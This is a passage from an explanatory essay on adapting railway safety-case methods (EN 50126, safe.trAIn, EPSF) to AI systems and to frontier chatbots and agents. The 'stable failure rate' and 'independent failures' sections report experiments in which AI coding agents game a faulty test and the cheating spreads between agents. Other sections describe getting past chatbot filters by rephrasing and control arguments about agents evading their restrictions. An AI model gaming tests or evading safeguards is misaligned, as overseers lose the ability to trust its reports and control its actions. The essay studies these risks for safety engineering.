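- Artificial images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. Researchers have ways to measure the gap, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately demonstrates its absence.
- The model may be unreliable in rare situations. The supplier would need a way to find these situations within the permitted operating conditions, and a reliable alarm for anything unlike the training data. Fraunhofer IKS developed a detector for unfamiliar objects, called PROWL, but the concern remained open.
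- The project did not address how to limit the model's uncertainty and monitor it in service.
- Conditions on the railway may drift away from the training data. Methods for detecting this exist, but the team had not applied them to the train.

The gap between artificial and real images also limits what the project's virtual tests can prove. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe.trAIn* that the project built a "Virtual Testfield" to simulate realistic scenes and evaluate the AI's robustness. Simulation lets a supplier safely test a thousand times whether the detector recognises a child on the track in heavy rain. But if the simulated child is easier to recognise than a real one, the results will overstate the detector's performance.

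The TÜVs carried out a conceptual assessment, which falls well short of approving a train for service. Zeller and Schnitzer say the example safety case covers only certain functions and AI-specific aspects. The argument also depends heavily on expert judgement. The team often could not determine how much a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so domain experts, safety engineers and AI specialists have to choose the thresholds together. Meeting all the thresholds would not by itself give the hourly failure rate required for the railway's safety calculation.

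The project also produced two specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines basic terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 provides a method for describing the operational design domain, the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 is more useful for a safety case because a supplier must describe the operating conditions precisely before it can show that its training data cover them.

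Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway company, uses goal structuring notation for ARGO, a robot that inspects the undersides of trains. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, plan a shadow experiment in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains, to test whether the new system is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose there are 100 defects and the worker finds 90. The robot finds 85 of those and seven that the worker missed. Its total of 92 is higher, but it misses five defects that the worker found. Walter and Hegemann leave open whether the seven extra finds can compensate for those five, and suggest that compensation might be allowed only between functions with the same safety integrity level (SIL).

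### Berlin's light rail and the French conditions

safe.trAIn needed a fairly detailed design before it could collect evidence. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, propose a method for an earlier stage, called SACRED. A proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin motivated the work, which Siemens Mobility supported. The system they analyse is still hypothetical and uses cameras at the front of the train to detect obstacles.

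SACRED has seven steps. Analysts describe the planned system and its surroundings, identify hazards, and check them against drivers' experience and accident reports. They then rank the hazards, plan responses to failures, compare the design with available technology, and set out the conditions for safe operation. If the check reveals a new source of hazards, they update the description, then identify and check the hazards again.

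The method separates physical hazards, such as a person on the track, from digital ones, which concern how the computer represents the scene. Hunter and colleagues want to avoid relying on average performance, because a model can do well on average and still fail consistently in a rare kind of situation. They leave the details of this split to later work, so the paper is more a plan for a safety case than evidence that the method works.

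The French railway safety authority, EPSF, has considered what it would need before authorising such systems. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) presents an internal working group's initial thoughts, not binding rules, and states that EPSF has no expertise in machine learning. It sets out four requirements:

- The applicant must be able to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a defined scope of use.
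- Monitoring must ensure that the system maintains this accuracy.
- After an incident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did.
- Operators and investigators must have the skills and tools to judge its outputs critically.

EPSF explains the first requirement with the example of a train that brakes when its detector identifies a person, animal, tree or rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed when it identifies smoke, to avoid stopping beside a fire. The train still brakes if the detector mistakes a person for a rock, but speeds up if it mistakes a person for smoke. Both errors lower overall accuracy by the same amount, so the safety case needs separate figures for "no obstacle" and "smoke".

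EPSF concludes that the model must stop learning when it enters service and that the train must record the model's input data, so that incidents can be reproduced. But it also lists as an open question whether freezing the model is necessary and sufficient.

### Retraining the detector after acceptance

Suppose the operator finds after a year in service that the detector often misses people in low sun. The supplier adds 20,000 images taken in low sun and retrains the model, without changing the hardware or the operating conditions. The rule that the standard applies only to modified parts is little help here because retraining can change every weight in the network, so the supplier should treat the whole model as new.

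| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| System definition and hazard analysis | Survive after a check, with a new model version |
| Camera and computer failure rates | Survive |
| Training program | Survives if the code is unchanged |
| Data quality | Check the new images and the combined data set |
| Miss rate and robustness | Repeat in full |
| Simulation and tests on the train's computer | Repeat |
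| Track tests | Repeat, starting without control of the train |
| Application conditions | Review, including any speed limit for low sun |
| Independent assessment | Reassess the changed safety case |

The supplier can easily run the new model on old recordings, but repeated use makes them less reliable as a test. In the earlier example, 30,000 encounters without a miss showed that the detector missed fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. A model with a miss rate just above that limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier trains 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The supplier should set aside some recordings for testing the final version and replace them once they have influenced its development.

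Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect suppliers to update models throughout a train's life because of anomalies in service, changing conditions or new legal requirements. They propose an automated sequence based on the EN 50126 life cycle. The supplier checks the data, trains the model and tests it alone, in simulation and on the target hardware. On the track, the model first runs in "shadow mode", without controlling the train, and then controls it. Each round of testing adds results to the safety case. After an independent assessment, the new version enters service and collects data for the next update.

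People still have to design the system architecture, and Zeller and colleagues think it is hardly possible to automate the safety analysis without experts. They also leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results after a change.

One objection is that acceptance assumes a fixed product, while a trained model needs frequent updates. Zeller and colleagues write that reassessment currently limits railway software updates to intervals of months or years. An operator might therefore have to keep using a model with a known weakness while a better one waits for approval. One response is to freeze and accept each version separately, and to automate as much of the evidence as possible. This works in principle, but the assessment can remain the bottleneck. If automation cuts testing from three months to one week and the assessment still takes six months, an update takes a little over six months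 instead of nine. While waiting for approval, the operator can add a protective condition, such as a lower speed in low sun.

Buhl and colleagues handle change by including a margin in the original case. Their illustrative case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original computing effort. Once changes exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. A margin based on computing effort would not suit the obstacle detector, because training on 20,000 images of low sun might take little computation and still make the model worse at seeing people in the rain.

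## Where the railway model fails for general-purpose AI

A limited search in December 2026 found no frontier-AI work that cites EN 50126 by name. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite it, but they write about AI used in railways. Buhl and colleagues list the European Union Agency for Railways and Britain's Railways Safety Case Regulations among their abbreviations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites IEC 61508 and its counterparts for nuclear plants and cars. Frontier-AI researchers have proposed several of the tools that EN 50126 uses, but they took them from aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

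### Risk limits and risk matrices

The proposal closest to a tolerable hazard rate is the risk threshold described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). It is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which a company or regulator sets before anyone estimates the risk. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These trigger additional scrutiny and safeguards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). For example, a capability threshold might be "can guide a novice through making a toxin", while a risk threshold might be "raises the yearly probability of a mass poisoning by no more than one in a million".

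Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer first chooses a risk threshold, then maps how a capability could lead to harm, and finally works out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds the threshold. EN 50126 similarly derives the requirements for a function from a tolerable hazard rate. But a railway supplier has to meet its target, whereas Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates so unreliable that risk thresholds should only inform decisions.

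*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends lower probability limits for worse outcomes, based on an aviation risk matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. For AI, it suggests that severity might range from 10–100 deaths to the total disempowerment of humanity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk unacceptable. It suggests applying the British ALARP principle, but ALARP covers only risks below an upper limit, and someone still has to set that limit.

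The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. Most sort models or risks into tiers. Cohere's framework comes closest to a risk matrix, because it grades the likelihood and severity of harm from low to very high. Magic uses numerical thresholds, but they are for scores on capability tests, not levels of risk. The frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, so developers have no such limit to divide among the parts of a system.

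### The case for borrowing from railways

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to call its risk acceptable after seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. They acknowledge that such a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, which is why independent review matters. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk and outside bodies inspect repeatedly, while AI companies mainly govern themselves.

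Feakins and colleagues also argue for keeping a hazard log from the start of development. They criticise frontier-AI safety cases for concentrating on whether tests find a problem at release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence.

Aviation's accident record supports this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, and they trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. For example, the designers of MCAS, the flight-control system involved in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, had not dealt with the possibility that one sensor might fail. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, developers should put at least as much effort into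 finding hazards as into testing models. They can look for hazards without knowing any failure rate, but the railway calculations depend on several further conditions.

### A bounded system in a known setting

Part 2 of EN 50126 (Estonian edition, EVS 2017) gives guidance on defining a system and its interfaces before the risk analysis. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and conclude that application developers would have to carry out the first five, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements.

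In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) similarly calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and lists 17 areas of application, from law to transport. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

Assessing the model inside each product works well for many uses and has a precedent in railway signalling. BSI's *Railway application communication signalling and processing system* extends EN 50129, to a limited degree, to general-purpose equipment such as power supplies when a supplier buys them for a safety-related system. A hospital could assess a model in the same way for one task, such as summarising discharge letters. A public chatbot, however, is itself a general-purpose product, and the same user may ask it about a contract, a rash and a chemical reaction within an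 hour.

### A nearly complete list of hazards

Nuclear engineers cannot plan for every possible event, so they choose a set of "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami. A wall built for a ten-metre wave also stops an eight-metre one. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily find a set that adequately covers AI applications. AI hazards differ in kind, so a chatbot that refuses to help a skilled hacker may still encourage a user's delusions.

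Developers' frameworks cover only some of the known risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks give less attention to, for example, unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, which looks for ways to misuse or break a system, will always miss some of them. They would require the developer to argue that its red team is good enough compared with the likely attackers.

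A more systematic search for hazards can help. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers hazards from interactions between people and parts of a system as well as from failed components. Khlaaf also recommends this method for complex systems. But analysts have to describe the system first, so the method works much better for a hospital's letter-writing tool than for a public chatbot. The exemption in EN 50126 for hazards beyond current knowledge does not solve this problem, because it would exempt far more hazards in a new general-purpose model than in railway equipment.

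### A stable failure rate

Khlaaf identifies two obstacles to applying established safety methods to AI. First, engineers cannot quantify a model's new kinds of failure the way they can quantify failures in control equipment, so they struggle to determine what risk is tolerable. Second, the methods that give them confidence in conventional software, such as formal verification, do not transfer to AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also rejects measuring software safety through random failures, whereas Braband and Schäbe would treat a model's errors as random. Even if they are right, a measured error rate is useful only if it still holds in service.

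Experiments with AI agents show how easily a rate can change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

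Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, compared with 94% of agents in a team who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The model's weights and the rule were the same throughout.

A developer can respond by measuring the rate in the exact configuration it will use. This works if the configuration is fixed, but an agent that reads emails or other agents' work receives new text every day.

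For rare catastrophes, there may be no failures to count. Koessler and colleagues mention splitting the estimate instead. Separate experts could judge how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack: conceiving the attack, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. This is the closest that frontier-AI work comes to apportionment, but it combines estimates into a total instead of dividing a limit into requirements. If the experts underestimate each of the five probabilities by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 243. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain events through conditional probabilities. These make the assumptions easier to inspect but do not supply the missing data.

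### Independent failures

On a railway, fog can blind two sensors at once. With AI agents, one agent's failure can also cause another to fail. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work was labelled "accepted". The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

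Copying between agents can greatly change a safety calculation. Suppose a company relies on three agents and is in danger only if all three cheat. If each cheats independently in 7% of cases, all three cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. If the second and third agents see the first one's accepted cheat and each copy it 94% of the time, all three cheat about once in 16 tasks, or 180 times as often. These figures combine two of Vaid's experimental conditions and do not predict how a real team would behave.

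In another experiment, adding an AI reviewer only partly stopped cheating from spreading. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. There is no universal contagion rate, but the experiments are enough to show that agents cannot simply be assumed to fail independently.

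Clymer and colleagues also reject the assumption that subsystems in large AI deployments cause catastrophes independently. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But a developer that catches one attempt may shut everything down, in which case the total risk is the probability that an attempt succeeds before one is caught. If 1% of attempts succeed, 9% are caught and the rest fail unnoticed, that probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This calculation is still too simple, because a system may learn from an attempt that fails unnoticed.

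A developer can make failures less dependent on one another by keeping agents apart or using different models. Vaid also suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that a diverse second system probably improves safety, but say the improvement is very difficult to quantify. A railway supplier could therefore add one as a precaution, but should not multiply the two systems' failure probabilities.

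### A safe state within reach

A stopped train is usually safe, but stopping an AI system can cause harm. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI so embedded in hospitals, electricity grids and food supply that a sudden shutdown would be highly damaging. An operator can prepare for this by keeping a manual procedure or a simpler system ready, as long as staff still know how to use it.

A chatbot can enter a safe state by refusing to answer, and a mistaken refusal usually does the user little harm. But the chatbot must first recognise the danger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Once the user has the answer, shutting down the chatbot does not undo the disclosure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between harms that a system can recover from and harms that it cannot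 reverse, such as the loss of secret information.

### Harm that comes from a malfunction

The calculations in EN 50126 start from functions that fail. Railway engineers often handle sabotage separately. For example, iTeh Standards' *prEN 50562-1:2025* (2025), a draft standard for railway power supplies, follows the EN 50126 life cycle but leaves malicious acts to a cybersecurity specification. This division is reasonable for equipment that an attacker has to break into or damage, but someone can misuse a chatbot just by asking it a question. The model may answer clearly and correctly, as its developer intended, and the harm comes from what the user does next.

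Khlaaf points out that safety engineering also covers harm from a system that meets its specification. A developer can therefore treat misuse as a hazard and make refusal a safety function, so that answering a dangerous request counts as a failure. This is the best way to fit misuse into the railway method. It works for plainly dangerous requests but poorly when the same explanation would help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack.

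AI systems also face attackers, who search for failures in a way that wear and corrosion do not. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous phrasing in 10,000. Someone who tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If they publish the phrasing that worked, everyone who copies it may get through until the developer blocks it. The filter's failure rate then depends on how hard attackers search and what they share.

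### Two cases compared

In the first of two invented cases, an AI agent that tidies a company's customer database might cause the deletion of records the company needs. The agent can only request deletions, up to 40 a year, and an employee has to approve each one. It has no access to the backups. In the second case, a public chatbot might help someone build a weapon that could kill 1,000 people.

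| Step | Database agent | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System and setting | One database with fixed permissions | Almost any user and subject |
| Hazard | Permanent loss of needed records | Help that makes a weapon possible |
| Target | At most one loss in 100 years | Possible to choose, but disputed |
| Apportionment | Request limit, approval and backups | No defensible shares |
| Demonstration | Test approvals and recovery | Test resistance to chosen attackers |

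For the database agent, the company can assume the worst and treat every request as wrong. If the employee mistakenly approves one wrong request in 50 and recovery from backup fails once in 100 attempts, the expected number of permanent losses is

40 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.008 per year

This is one loss in 125 years, which meets the target. By the 95% rule used earlier, the company could support the two probabilities with tests in which the employee rejects all 150 planted wrong requests and all 300 recoveries succeed.

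The calculation doesn't rely on the model to meet any of the target, so it still holds if the agent's error rate jumps from 7% to 94%. But it depends on the permissions. To test these, the company could follow Clymer and colleagues' "control arguments" by assuming that the agent will look for the best way around its restrictions and having a red team try to find one. The company also has to keep backups long enough for someone to notice a mistake. If they expire after 30 days and staff check the database once a year, most wrongly approved deletions will be permanent.

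For the chatbot, the developer can name the hazard and begin to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues work through an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer cannot fully remove relevant information from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, adds further safeguards and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This process produces a traceable record of decisions, but no probability for any step.

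A government could also set a risk target. Koessler and colleagues report that limits for accidents killing 1,000 people range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that the model causes, because people can attempt an attack without AI. It is unclear whether the baseline risk should include the risk from rival chatbots. If it does, ten companies could each claim to add very little to a risk they have created together.

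The method fails at apportionment, the step that divides the tolerable risk into smaller allowances. Suppose the government tolerates an increase of 10⁻⁷ per year in the probability of a successful attack. If ten capable people try to use the chatbot for an attack each year, each attempt can add at most 10⁻⁸. If 1,000 people try, the allowance falls to 10⁻¹⁰. Developers know how people use their models, and governments have intelligence about possible attackers, but neither has a reliable count of how many people will try. The developer would then have to divide the allowance between refusal training, filters and account checks. It cannot multiply their failure probabilities, because an attacker who gets past one safeguard can keep adjusting the request until it passes the next.

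The developer can still test the chatbot against a "design basis threat", which is an attacker with specified skills and resources. Bloomfield and Rushby take this concept from the nuclear and financial sectors. If five trained chemists fail to get useful help in three months, the developer has good evidence that the chatbot can resist a similar group. But the developer does not know how many such groups there are, or how often a more capable one will try.
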